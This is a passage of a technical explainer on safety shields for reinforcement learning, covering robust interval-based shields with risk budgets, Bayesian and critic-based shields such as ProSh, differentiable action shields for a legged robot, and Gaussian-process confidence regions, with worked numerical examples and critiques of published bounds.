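The worst-case calculation first sets each outcome's probability to the lower end of its interval, which leaves 0.15 to assign. It then gives as much of this as possible to the fall and the remaining 0.11 to the slide. The action's risk is then 8.8%, compared with 4.6% at the observed frequencies. With a limit of 5%, a shield built from the observed frequencies would allow the action, but a robust shield would block it.

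Robust value iteration repeats this calculation for every action in every state. One round replaces each risk estimate $\beta(s)$ with

$$(B\beta)(s) = \min_a \; \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mu}\big[\beta(s')\big] ,$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of allowed probabilities. Unsafe states always keep the value 1.

The shield needs a table $\beta$ that satisfies $(B\beta)(s) \le \beta(s)$ in every state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call such a table an inductive value function. This condition means the agent always has an action whose worst-case average risk at the next step is no higher than the table's risk for the current state. Repeating the backup therefore never raises the values, and they never fall below the lowest worst-case risk that any policy can achieve. So the table is an upper bound on that risk.

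As with exact backups, estimates that start at the worst case of 1 never rise, so they satisfy the condition after any number of rounds. Estimates that start at 0 usually violate it, because the next backup raises them.

### Carrying the budget from step to step

Robust Shielding gives the agent a violation budget $y$, which starts at $p$ and changes after every step. The agent chooses a probability distribution $\rho$ over actions. For each action $a$ it also chooses a new budget $v_a(s')$ for every state that could come next. The shield accepts the choice if

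$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \rho}\Big[\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mu}\big[v_a(s')\big]\Big] \le y \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_a(s') \ge \beta(s') .$$

Even in the worst case, the next budget is on average no larger than the current one. The second condition ensures that the agent never enters a state with a smaller budget than it needs there.

Suppose the robot has made 1,000 trials and uses a single interval for all ten steps, which gives an upper bound of 0.37% per step. The path needs a budget of 3.6%, which is within the 5% limit. A fall counts as a budget of 1, so the first step leaves at most 4.6% if the robot is still on the path. When it reaches the charging station, it has 1.4% left.

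The robot cannot now simply cross the path again, because that would need another 3.6%. But it can choose at random, taking the path with a probability of up to 39% and the long route otherwise. This is the same principle as mixing a new action with a safe baseline.

A shield without this memory would compare 3.6% with the full 5% each time and allow every crossing. After three crossings, the worst-case risk would be 10.5%. The 2025 shield also tracked the remaining allowance for this reason, but many others do not. Brorholt and colleagues leave past risk out of their shield to keep the computation manageable, and they look only a limited number of steps ahead, 100 by default. In one of their environments, the agent picks one of two roads and then follows it for 100 steps. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield,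 while with 100 steps or more, none were. In another environment, where an agent collected rewards near a gravity well, extending the look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield has two properties if the table's value at the start is at most $p$. The first is realisability, which means that an agent that has obeyed the shield so far can always continue to obey it, whatever probabilities the adversary chooses. The conditions on the budget and the table guarantee that the agent's budget is at least $\beta(s)$ and that some action has a worst-case next risk of at most $\beta(s)$, so the agent can always take that action and use the table's values as its next budgets. Unlike the shield of Brorholt and colleagues, this shield therefore needs no emergency rule for states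 where every action exceeds the limit.

The second property is soundness, which means that every policy that obeys the shield violates the safety rule with probability at most $p$. Once a violation has happened, the budget is 1 and stays there. The probability of a violation by any given time is therefore at most the average budget at that time, which never rises above $p$. The same limit applies whether the policy comes from a trained or an untrained neural network. If the true probabilities lie in the intervals with 95% confidence, the limit also holds in the real environment with 95% confidence.

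A designer can still lose reward by stopping value iteration early. Let $e$ be the largest difference between the table and the exact worst-case risks, and let $\beta_0$ be the table's value at the start. In a robust MDP whose reward per step is at most $Z$ in size, the best policy under the shield earns at most

$$\frac{2Z}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{e}{e+p-\beta_0}$$

less than the best safe policy. For the robot's path, $p - \beta_0$ is 0.0138. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $Z = 1$ and an error of 0.001, the bound on the loss is 13.5, when the highest possible return is 100. (If the shield merges states, the theorem needs an extra condition, which ensures that the merged history still identifies the actual one.) More computation reduces this loss without changing the safety guarantee.

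The corresponding theorem for the real environment also has to account for the width of the intervals and is much weaker. Suppose some safe policy stays five percentage points within the limit, again with $\gamma = 0.99$. To guarantee a loss of at most 20 out of 100, the estimated transition distributions would have to be accurate to about 0.00001. Estimating a transition probability of 0.1 that accurately would take billions of samples. The experiments used at most 20,000 samples per action and often came close to the reward of a shield with exact probabilities, so the theorem's bound greatly overstates the loss in practice.

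### Experiments with learned intervals

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in three environments, with two variants of each. In the media-streaming task, an agent has to keep a buffer from running empty, and a fast connection fills it more reliably than a slow one. In the gridworld, the agent should avoid bombs while moving to coloured goals. In the Pacman task, the agent collects coins while a ghost chases it.

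| Environment | Violation | Highest permitted probability | States in the shield's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Over 50 uses of the fast connection in 100 steps | 0.50 | 1,040 |
| Media streaming with a danger level | The level rises above 20 | 0.50 | 2,222 |
| Gridworld | The agent enters a bomb cell | 0.50 | 225 |
| Gridworld with first aid | After a bomb, the agent doesn't get two consecutive steps of first aid in time | 0.01 | 4,950 |
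| Pacman | The ghost catches the agent | 0.05 | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pacman | The ghost catches the agent | 0.50 | 4,624 |

The first-aid rule depends on what happened earlier as well as on the agent's current position, so the shield combines the position with a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress through the rule. The automaton has 22 states, so the model grows from 225 states to 4,950.

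A simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state, and the overall confidence level was 95%. PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, then trained the agent with the shield active. The learned part of the agent chose two actions and how to divide the probability between them. A fixed rule set the next budgets by adding the largest amount the current budget allowed to $\beta$, using the same amount for every possible next state and capping each result at 1. If the values of $\beta$ did not fit the current budget even with nothing added, a safe distribution computed in advance replaced the agent's choice.

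Two versions of the robust shield, one with a known graph and one with only a known $p_{\min}$, met the required safety level wherever the designers could build them. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned a high reward but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, for example in Pacman. One reason is that a transition with a probability of 0.1 has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten samples, and the shield then assumes it is impossible. The agent can also prefer actions whose danger the sample happened to understate, much like an agent that picks the action with the lowest estimate from an ordinary critic.

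With too little data, no robust shield existed for some tasks. In slippery Pacman, the intervals were at first so wide that no policy could meet the limit in the worst case. The version without a known graph also needed a minimum number of samples before it could rule out unseen transitions. With more data, the robust shields became less restrictive, and the reward approached that of a shield with exact probabilities.

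The experiments provide limited evidence of safety, because four of the six tasks allow a violation in half of all runs. The results average over only three random seeds, with 15 episodes per evaluation. By the Clopper–Pearson formula, 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a risk of up to 22%, and 45 episodes with a risk of up to 7.9%. These samples are large enough to expose a shield that fails often, as the one based on observed frequencies did, but too small to confirm the first-aid task's 1% limit. Confidence in the shield for that task has to come mainly from the proof.

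### Where the samples come from

The proof assumes that the data already exist. In the experiments, the simulator could start from any state and run any action as often as necessary. Taking 20,000 samples for each of the 1,125 state-action pairs in the 225-state gridworld gives 22.5 million samples in total.

A real robot can't safely collect its data this way. To try each of the ten steps on its path 1,000 times, it would take 10,000 steps beside the drop, and at $q = 0.001$ it would fall about ten times. The guarantee covers the agent's training under the finished shield, but not the sampling beforehand. A simulator makes the falls harmless, but the intervals then describe the simulator's transition probabilities. If the real path is more slippery, more samples only narrow the intervals around the wrong values.

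*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses a fixed dataset collected by an existing policy. It puts Hoeffding intervals on the transition probabilities and assumes that the transition graph is known. The shield guarantees, with high confidence, that after each permitted action some policy can still keep the future risk within the limit. It ignores risk already taken, so unlike a carried budget, it does not limit the total risk of a run.

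They added the shield to two methods that try to improve on the existing policy, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most when the dataset was small. In their largest task, a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. However, the dataset may contain few examples of some actions, and no more can be collected. If no action in a state meets the limit, this shield allows the actions that come closest to meeting it.

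A robust shield also needs a finite model, although the full environment can be much larger. The Pacman maze used for Robust Shielding has 28 free cells, which allow up to $2^{28}$ arrangements of coins. Coins do not affect whether the ghost catches the agent, so the shield's model includes only positions and directions. Merging states like this is valid if they have the same safety labels, the same available actions and the same possible transition probabilities between merged states. The robot's model could omit battery level if it doesn't affect the robot's footing, but it would have to include ice, because icy and dry paths have different risks of falling.

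### Checking the data more than once

Kueffner and colleagues show that collecting more samples and trying again when the first batch is too small to build a shield can invalidate the confidence level. A 95% interval has at most a 5% chance of being wrong when the sample size is fixed in advance, but a designer who keeps adding data until the result looks good has many chances to stop when the sample is misleading. Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most of the published work they examined on this kind of verification.

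A simple correction is to give the first attempt an error probability of $\delta/2$, the second $\delta/4$, and so on, so that the total never exceeds $\delta$. By the tenth attempt, the error probability is $\delta/1{,}024$, which raises the required number of trials without a fall from 1,888 to 3,239 for the path in the model with 400 transitions. Kueffner and colleagues recommend confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to be valid at all sample sizes at once. Together with a more efficient way of choosing samples, these reduced the number of samples by a factor of 50 on average compared with the previous best method.

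The same problem affects shields that agents rebuild during training. Brorholt and colleagues divide the error probability of their Hoeffding intervals among the transitions but not among successive updates, so the stated confidence does not cover all of training. Their default intervals are narrower but have no guarantee for finite data. The Hoeffding version sometimes did not become precise enough to be useful.

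### Starting from a prior belief

An agent can avoid the separate sampling phase if it starts with a belief about the transition probabilities and updates it as it acts. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) represents this belief with a Dirichlet distribution, which gives each possible outcome a positive weight. The expected probability of an outcome is its share of the total weight. Each time an outcome occurs, its weight goes up by 1, and a larger total means the agent is more certain.

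From these weights, the agent estimates the mean $\bar\rho$ and variance $V$ of the risk over the next few steps. It then computes

$$\Phi = \bar\rho + \sqrt{\frac{V\,C}{1-C}} ,$$

where $C$ is the required confidence. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and variance, the agent should believe with probability at least $C$ that the risk is below $\Phi$. It allows the actions for which $\Phi$ is within the limit. If there are none, it takes the action with the lowest expected risk.

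Suppose the robot's prior gives falling and not falling a weight of 1 each. After 100 safe steps, its expected risk per step is 1.0%, and $\Phi$ at 95% confidence is 5.2%. The Clopper–Pearson bound from the same data is 3.6%. But if the prior weight for not falling is 96, $\Phi$ is already 5.5% before the first step. The prior then counts for about as much as 100 safe steps, even if no one has ever walked on the path. Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true probability at least as often as their confidence level states, whatever that probability is, while the Bayesian bound is reliable only if the prior is reasonable.

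The results of the experiments depended heavily on the prior. An agent had to cross a slippery bridge on a 20-by-20 grid. It moved in the intended direction 96% of the time and slipped in each of the four other ways 1% of the time. Mitta and colleagues averaged the results over ten agents.

| Prior belief | Risk limit | Failures | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes equally likely | 1% | 417.9 | 1,500 |
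| All outcomes equally likely | 33% | 54.2 | 500 |
| Each slip has a probability of 6.25% | 1% | 0.5 | 500 |
| Each slip has a probability of 1%, which is correct | 1% | 14.4 | 500 |
| Each slip has a probability of 1%, which is correct | 0.33% | 1.1 | 500 |
| No risk estimate, only a penalty | none | 990.5 | 1,500 |

At a limit of 1%, the agent that overestimated slipping had far fewer failures than the one with the correct prior. The correct prior allowed the agent to walk right next to unsafe states, where it sometimes slipped, whereas the pessimistic one kept it a step further away. This supports starting with an overestimate, within limits. But when the agent could also move diagonally, the same pessimistic prior led to only 17.6 successful crossings in 500 episodes, with 14.5 failures.

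A strict limit can make matters worse, as it did for the agent that knew nothing about the outcomes. When this agent first came near a hazard, it judged every action over the limit and picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action then looked the safest, so the agent kept repeating it. In one run, it kept choosing to stay where it was until it slipped.

Mitta and colleagues' bound is also approximate, because they estimate the mean and variance from a linear approximation of the risk. In the bridge task, the agent looked two steps ahead. The required confidence $C$ falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so the agent eventually relies on the expected risk alone in states it has visited often.

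## Shields that rely on a learned cost critic

A robust shield needs a finite model and samples of every action, so it doesn't suit a robot with continuous movements. ProSh (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, released October 2025, revised May 2026) also carries a risk budget from step to step, but it estimates danger with a learned critic, so it needs neither a model nor a simulator. The tradeoff is that its guarantee includes a term for the critic's error, and the size of that error is unknown to the agent.

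### Restraining probabilities instead of actions

ProSh limits how often the agent takes a risky action, which can give more reward than forbidding it. Suppose the robot beside the drop has the correct value $q = 0.01$, so the short route has a risk of 9.6%, and the budget is 5%. The budget limits the average over runs, so the robot can choose the short route at random in 52% of them. This brings the average risk to 5% and shortens the average journey from 30 steps to about 19.5. A shield that blocks every action over the budget would send the robot the long way each time. A rule that every run must stay within the budget would do the same, because a run with a fall has a cost of 1.

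The ProSh policy also chooses between two actions at random. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, two actions per state are enough to earn the highest reward the budget permits.

### One step with a risk budget

The critic's output $Q_b(s,a)$ estimates the lowest expected discounted cost that the agent can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The fallback action is the one with the lowest estimate in that state, denoted $Q_b(s)$. Nobody has checked this action in advance, so its safety depends on the critic's accuracy.

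In state $s$, with a remaining budget $x$, the agent goes through these steps:

1. The policy proposes a probability $P_a$ for each action and assigns the action a risk $y_a$, which is the expected cost the agent may incur from now on if it takes that action. This risk must be at least $Q_b(s,a)$.
2. The shield computes the average risk $\bar y = \sum_a P_a y_a$. If this is at most $x$, the proposal stands.
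3. If it is higher, the shield moves a share $\lambda$ of the probability to the fallback action, which is just enough to bring the average down to $x$:

$$\lambda = \frac{\bar y - x}{\bar y - Q_b(s)} .$$

4. The agent draws an action, executes it and reaches state $s'$ with a new budget of

$$x' = Q_b(s') + \frac{y_a - Q_b(s,a)}{\gamma} .$$

The new budget covers the critic's lowest cost estimate from $s'$, plus any risk the policy assigned beyond the minimum. If $x$ is below $Q_b(s)$, no mixture fits the budget, and the agent takes the fallback action with probability 1.

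At the start, an accurate critic estimates a risk of 0.096 for the short route and 0 for the long one. If the policy proposes the short route with certainty, $\lambda$ is 0.48, and the robot takes the short route 52% of the time. After the first step along that route, its budget is about 8.6%, the risk of the remaining nine steps. The budget has risen from 5% because the random choice between routes has already been made, and the runs that take the long route keep the average risk at 5%.

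### How critic error becomes slack

Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the critic's estimate and the true minimal cost $Q^*$. Substituting the new budget into the cost of one step plus the discounted budget for the rest gives

$$c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[x'] = y_a + \Big(c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q_b(s')] - Q_b(s,a)\Big) .$$

For a perfect critic, the bracket is zero by the Bellman equation, so the agent spends exactly the risk it assigned. For an imperfect one, $Q_b(s')$ can be too high by $\Delta$ while $Q_b(s,a)$ is too low by $\Delta$. The bracket is then $(1+\gamma)\Delta$, or slightly less than $2\Delta$. The agent can overspend by this amount again at every later step, so the excess adds up to at most

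$$2\Delta\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma} .$$

If the starting budget $x_0$ is at least $Q_b(s_0)$, the expected cost of the run is at most $x_0 + 2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where the second term is the slack in the guarantee.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the slack is 20. Four of the six ProSh experiments had a budget of 10, so the theorem would bound their expected cost only at 30. Reducing the slack to 1 requires $\Delta \le 0.005$. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.995 for costs, which doubles the slack to 40 and halves the maximum error for a slack of 1 to 0.0025.

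A small example shows that the bound is almost exact. Suppose there is a single state with two actions, one with no cost and one with a cost of 0.2 per step, both of which return the agent to that state. The critic estimates 0.1 for both, so each estimate is wrong by 0.1. An agent with a budget of 0.1 can assign that risk to the costly action, and its budget afterwards is again 0.1. It can therefore take the costly action forever, at a total discounted cost of 20, which is 19.9 over the budget. In practice, training would soon correct this critic, since every step provides evidence against its estimate. An agent would exceed its budget by close to the full slack only if it kept meeting new errors of this kind throughout the run.

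Training the critic to overestimate cost does not automatically make this shield safer. A critic that is 0.1 too high everywhere causes no slack, and one that is 0.1 too low everywhere causes a slack of only 0.1. But an overestimate in just one state can let the agent incur too much cost, because its budget on arriving there includes $Q_b(s')$. If the critic overestimates the cost of a corridor by 5 without also raising its estimate for the step into the corridor, the agent enters with a budget 5 higher than it should be.

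The slack disappears if $Q_b(s,a) \ge c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q_b(s')]$ for every action, even if the estimates are far above $Q^*$. A table that starts at its worst value meets this condition after any number of exact backups. The robust shield requires a similar condition, but ProSh's training does not enforce this one.

### Reasons to expect the error to vanish

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues offer three grounds for expecting $\Delta$ to approach zero during training.

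Tabular Q-learning converges to the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which a shield is there to prevent. Convergence is also guaranteed only in the limit, so the result places no bound on $\Delta$ after a million steps.

The second concerns deep Q-learning with very large networks, which converges if training drives the error on the data to zero and the weights stay close to their starting values. ProSh's networks have two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, and no one has shown that they meet these conditions. Even a perfect fit to the data would not be enough, because $\Delta$ is the largest error anywhere, including in states the agent has never visited.

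The third is a guarantee for learning from a batch of $n$ records, where the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. At that rate, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.005 takes 400 times as much data. Such guarantees also usually limit the average error over the data, which can be small even when the largest error is large.

None of these arguments includes a measurement of $\Delta$ during training, and measuring it directly would require the true minimal costs. The bracketed term in the derivation is easier to check because it compares the critic's estimates at consecutive steps. Kwon and colleagues report this kind of mismatch for their critics on unfamiliar tasks. The check would cover only the states the agent visits, but it would at least show whether the slack was nearer to 1 or to 40.

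### Starting below the budget

The margin that ProSh subtracts from its starting budget must be at least $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ to cover the whole slack. For a budget of 10, this minimum would equal the entire budget with an error of $\Delta = 0.05$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, or with an error of only 0.025 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.995.

Exploration needs a margin of its own. If the agent follows some other, arbitrary policy with probability $\xi$ at each step, its expected cost rises by at most

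$$\frac{\xi\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-(1-\xi)\gamma\big)} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, one random action per thousand steps can add as much as 9.1 to the discounted cost. In the experiments, the agent added random noise to every action, which corresponds to $\xi = 1$ in this formula. The bound then becomes $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible cost. The noise was small and probably did much less harm than an arbitrary policy would, but the theorem does not account for its size.

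The published experiment settings do not include the margin. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that future versions could adapt the margin to the critic's accuracy over time, so that the agent is also safe early in training. That would be a form of conservative initialisation, but it would need a reliable estimate of $\Delta$.

### Differences between the two versions

The 2026 version gives the slack as $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ throughout. The 2025 version uses that formula too, but also gives the slack as $2\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ and, in two other places, as roughly half as much. In the example with two actions, these formulas come to 20, 19.8 and about 10. The agent exceeded its budget by 19.9, so only $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ is large enough. The 2026 version also changes the budget update to the form used above.

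The 2025 version describes an implementation that does not match the definition. The risk assigned to an action must be at least the critic's estimate, so the program should use the larger of the policy's assigned risk and the critic's estimate, but the published formula uses the smaller. Suppose the budget is 5, the critic estimates a cost of 8 for an action, and the policy assigns it a risk of 0. The shield should use 8, which would require it to mix in the fallback action, but the published formula would use 0 and allow the dangerous action.

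Two other formulas look reversed. The critic's training target leans towards the lower of two cost estimates, which makes underestimation worse, and the fallback policy's training objective rewards a higher estimated cost. All three formulas would be right if the program stored costs as negative numbers, but the formula for $\lambda$ works only with positive ones. The error may therefore be in the description rather than the code. The 2026 version is a three-page summary that leaves out the implementation, so it does not show which is wrong.

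### Results on six tasks

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. In two tasks, a robot had to run or hop as fast as possible, with a cost of 1 for each time step above a speed limit. In the others, a simple point-like robot or a car had to circle inside a boundary or reach a goal while avoiding hazards. They trained for a million time steps, with three random seeds.

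Four of the five comparison methods were CPO, FOCOPS (a simpler relative of CPO), and two versions of TD3 (a learning algorithm for continuous actions) with an adjustable cost penalty. The fifth, PPO-Saute, is designed to keep each individual run within the budget.

| Task | Budget | ProSh's cost during training | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 10 | Always within budget | One TD3 version performed about as well |
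| One-legged hopper | 10 | Always within budget | PPO-Saute was safe and earned the most reward |
| Point robot, circling | 10 | Over budget at first, then within it | PPO-Saute was safe but earned less |
| Car, circling | 10 | Over budget at first, then within it | PPO-Saute was safe but earned less |
| Point robot, reaching a goal | 5 | Not reliably within budget | Only PPO-Saute was safe, with very little reward |
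| Car, reaching a goal | 5 | Average within budget, but not the spread between seeds | Only PPO-Saute was always safe, with very little reward |

ProSh's violations were small and occasional, and it combined safety and reward better than most of the alternatives. The violations were far smaller than a slack of 40 would allow, but the results do not test the theorem, since neither $\Delta$ nor the margin is known.

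The runner and the hopper may also have avoided violations partly because of their tasks. An untrained robot can hardly run fast enough to break a speed limit, so the critic had time to learn before its errors mattered. In the circling tasks, where a clumsy robot can leave the permitted area, the robots committed violations at the start. The fallback policy also took over at a random step in every second or third episode, which gave the critic data on how costly the supposedly safest behaviour was.

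### Why optimality needs a deterministic environment

The safety bound holds in stochastic environments, but the proof that ProSh can match the best reward does not, because the budget update leaves the agent with the same spare risk, $(y_a - Q_b(s,a))/\gamma$, whichever state it reaches next.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a mine full of ore or to an empty one. Entering either mine incurs a cost of 1, and entering the full one earns a reward of 10. If the agent has a spare risk budget of 0.5 (ignoring discounting), the best plan is to always enter the full mine and never the empty one, for an average cost of 0.5 and an average reward of 5. ProSh gives the agent a budget of 0.5 at both mines, so it can enter the full mine only half the times it gets there. This lowers the average reward to 2.5, and the budget at the empty mine is wasted. The problem does not arise in a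 deterministic environment, where each action leads to one known state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning a function that directs more of the budget to the states where taking risks earns more reward.

Even in the deterministic case, the result guarantees only that some shielded policy with a cost of at most $d + 4\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget $d$. With $d = 10$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, that limit is 50.

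### Training the policy through the shield

ProSh's shield is differentiable, so the learning algorithm can calculate how a small change in the policy's proposal would change the shield's output. The policy proposes two actions, and the shield adjusts their probabilities and adds a fallback action as a third. Training improves the expected reward of this mixture, so the policy learns to propose actions that the shield changes little.

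*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) presents a differentiable shield for a simulated four-legged robot. Its critic predicts whether the robot will stay on its feet for the next $H$ steps, a window that moves forward at each step, rather than estimating a total cost. It is trained on recorded runs, in which a step is labelled unsafe if a fall followed within $H$ steps. Unlike a critic trained with the Bellman equation, it does not build its targets from its own estimates, so errors do not pass from one step to the next. However, it does not account for dangers beyond the window.

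The critic gives each state and action a safety score $h$. The shield requires

$$h_t - 0.5 \;\ge\; 0.5\,\big(h_{t-1} - 0.5\big) ,$$

where the 0.5 subtracted from each score is the safety margin. The robot's distance above the margin may at most halve in one step. From a score of 0.9 it may drop to 0.7 and then to 0.6, but as long as the rule holds, it never falls below 0.5. From 0.3, it has to climb to at least 0.4.

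If the proposed action $u_0$ would leave the score short by an amount $k$, the shield changes it to

$$u = u_0 + \frac{k}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/1000}\; g ,$$

where $g$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest and $\sigma$ is the disagreement within an ensemble of five critics. Because this is a single formula, the shield does not have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. An extra term in the training loss also penalises the policy for each correction.

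### What the fixed margin covers

The margin is meant to leave room for errors in the score. Ju and colleagues set it to 0.5 without explaining why or reporting results for other values. If the score is a probability, 0.5 allows an even chance of falling within the window. If it is the network's raw output, before conversion to a probability, 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance of staying upright. ProSh has a formula for how large its margin must be for a given error, but Ju and colleagues give none, and they prove no bound on falls.

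Disagreement among the critics affects the shield in two opposite ways. It lowers the score, which averages the most pessimistic 40% of the critics (two out of five), and so makes the shield stricter. But it also makes the formula's correction to the action smaller. This is meant to relax the shield somewhat when the critics are uncertain, although a cautious shield should stay strict in that case. The reduction is usually tiny. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and a gradient $g$ of length 1, the correction delivers over 99.9% of the required improvement. With a gradient of length 0.01, where the action barely affects the predicted safety, it delivers 53%.

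Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground with varied physics, then tested it with stronger pushes, noisy actions and uneven terrain, using five seeds. They compared their shield with an ordinary policy and with a policy that had a learned shield looking one step ahead. Under pushes, the new shield had the highest success rate on both kinds of terrain. Under noisy actions, the ordinary policy soon failed almost every time, while the shielded robots completed many more episodes.

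Of the four window lengths tested (1, 10, 25 and 50 steps), 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. The shield reacted too late with one step, and became too cautious and sometimes less successful with 50. However, the published settings list a window of five steps, so it isn't clear which length the main results used.

They also compared the critic with SafeFall, a fall predictor designed for humanoid robots.

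| | New critic, flat | SafeFall, flat | New critic, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls it failed to predict | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms in safe episodes | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Average warning before a fall | 30 steps | 12 steps | 25 steps | 17 steps |

The new critic missed fewer falls and gave earlier warnings, but it raised more false alarms. Its rate of missed falls more than doubled on terrain unlike the terrain it was trained on, with the margin still at 0.5. There is also reason for some caution about these rates, because Ju and colleagues report an overall accuracy of only 62% on flat ground. A critic that misjudges about 8% of the unsafe episodes and 7% of the safe ones should be right more than 90% of the time.

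## Confidence regions for continuous dynamics

ProSh's guarantee depends on an error that the agent cannot measure, and Ju and colleagues chose their safety margin without a formula. If a robot's movements vary smoothly with its state and actions, a Gaussian process can provide an error bound. SafeMDP used this statistical model to map safe terrain, and the methods below use it to predict the dynamics, meaning the next state given the current state and action. The bound covers states the robot has never visited, but only if the designer knows in advance how irregular the true dynamics can be.

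### A prediction with an error range

A Gaussian process starts from a kernel $k(z,z')$, a function that sets how closely the values at two inputs should agree. For dynamics, an input $z$ is a state and an action. After $n$ noisy measurements $y$, the model returns a mean and an uncertainty for every input:

$$\mu_n(z) = k_z^\top (K+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} y , \qquad \sigma_n(z)^2 = k(z,z) - k_z^\top (K+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} k_z .$$

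Here $k_z$ contains the kernel values between $z$ and the measured inputs, $K$ contains those among the measured inputs, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The uncertainty is small near the measurements and returns to its original size far from them. For a fixed kernel, it depends only on where the robot has measured, not on the measured values.

The confidence region contains every function $f$ that satisfies

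$$|f(z)-\mu_n(z)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(z) \quad \text{for all } z ,$$

and the aim is to choose $\beta_n$ so that the true function is in this region with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Suppose the robot's wheels slip sideways by $f(x)$ centimetres at position $x$ on the narrow path, and a slip of 1 cm sends it over the edge. The kernel is $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, with positions in metres. The robot makes one exact measurement at the start of the path, $x=0$, and finds no slip. The mean is then zero everywhere, and the uncertainty in centimetres is $\sqrt{1-e^{-x^2}}$. This is 0.10 cm at 10 cm from the start, 0.47 cm at 50 cm and 0.99 cm at 2 metres.

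To choose $\beta$, the designer needs a suitable kernel, a correct noise model and an upper limit $B$ on the function's norm. The norm measures how irregular a function is relative to the kernel, so a narrow spike has a larger norm than a gentle slope of the same height. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2025) lists these conditions and cites a proof that they guarantee a valid $\beta$. With exact measurements, $\beta = B$ is enough. Noise adds a further term, which grows with the amount of data and the required confidence.

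### Guessing the norm too low

In the example, the robot may go wherever $B\sigma(x)$ is below 1 cm. The distance it may travel after a single measurement therefore depends strongly on $B$.

| Assumed limit $B$ | Distance the robot treats as safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | The whole path |
| 2 | 54 cm |
| 3 | 34 cm |
| 10 | 10 cm |

If the designer assumes a norm of 2 and the true norm is 3, the shield permits the robot to drive 50 cm along the path, to a place where the slip could be 1.41 cm. If the designer assumes a norm of 1, the confidence region stays below 1 cm everywhere, so the shield permits the whole path after one measurement. A narrow crack is harder to rule out. If the slip rises from zero at the measured point to 1 cm only ten centimetres away, the norm must be about 10, so only a designer who assumed at least that norm would have accounted for the crack.

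Data cannot confirm that $B$ is high enough. With exact measurements, the smallest norm of any function that fits them is $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$, and new data can only raise this minimum. After the robot's one measurement, the minimum is zero. A designer who estimates $B$ from the data will therefore tend to set it too low. The robot can discover the mistake when it slips further than the region allows, but that slip may take it over the edge.

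The kernel can cause the same problem. If the designer assumes that slip varies over distances of two metres instead of one, every finite distance in the table doubles. People often fit this length to the data, but the theorem assumes they fixed the kernel beforehand.

### Expanding a set of safe policies

The idea of expanding a safe set with such regions goes back to SafeOpt, an algorithm for safe Bayesian optimisation that Sui and colleagues published in 2015. SafeOpt tunes a system's settings, such as a controller's gains, starting from settings known to be safe. It tries a new setting only if the lower confidence bound on its safety is above the limit, and each result can bring more settings into the safe set. If $B$ is too low, the lower bound is too high, and SafeOpt may test an unsafe setting.

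This approach works best with few settings. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to continuous dynamics using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must keep falling for the system to stay stable. Their method requires someone to reset the system at every time step, and it divides the state space into a grid to compute the safe set.

ActSafe applies safe expansion to whole policies. It starts with a set of policies known to be safe. Before each run, it considers all the dynamics that fit its confidence regions and finds the highest expected cost of each safe policy $\pi'$, written $P_n(\pi')$. It then adds any policy $\pi$ that is close enough to a safe one:

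$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d .$$

The distance $D$ limits how much more the new policy could cost. For a run of $T$ steps, it is

$$D(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[\min\{L_c\Delta_t,\,2c_{\max}\} + T c_{\max}\min\{L_f\Delta_t/\sigma_w,\,1\}\Big] ,$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the two policies' actions, and $L_c$ and $L_f$ are the fastest rates at which the cost and the dynamics can change.

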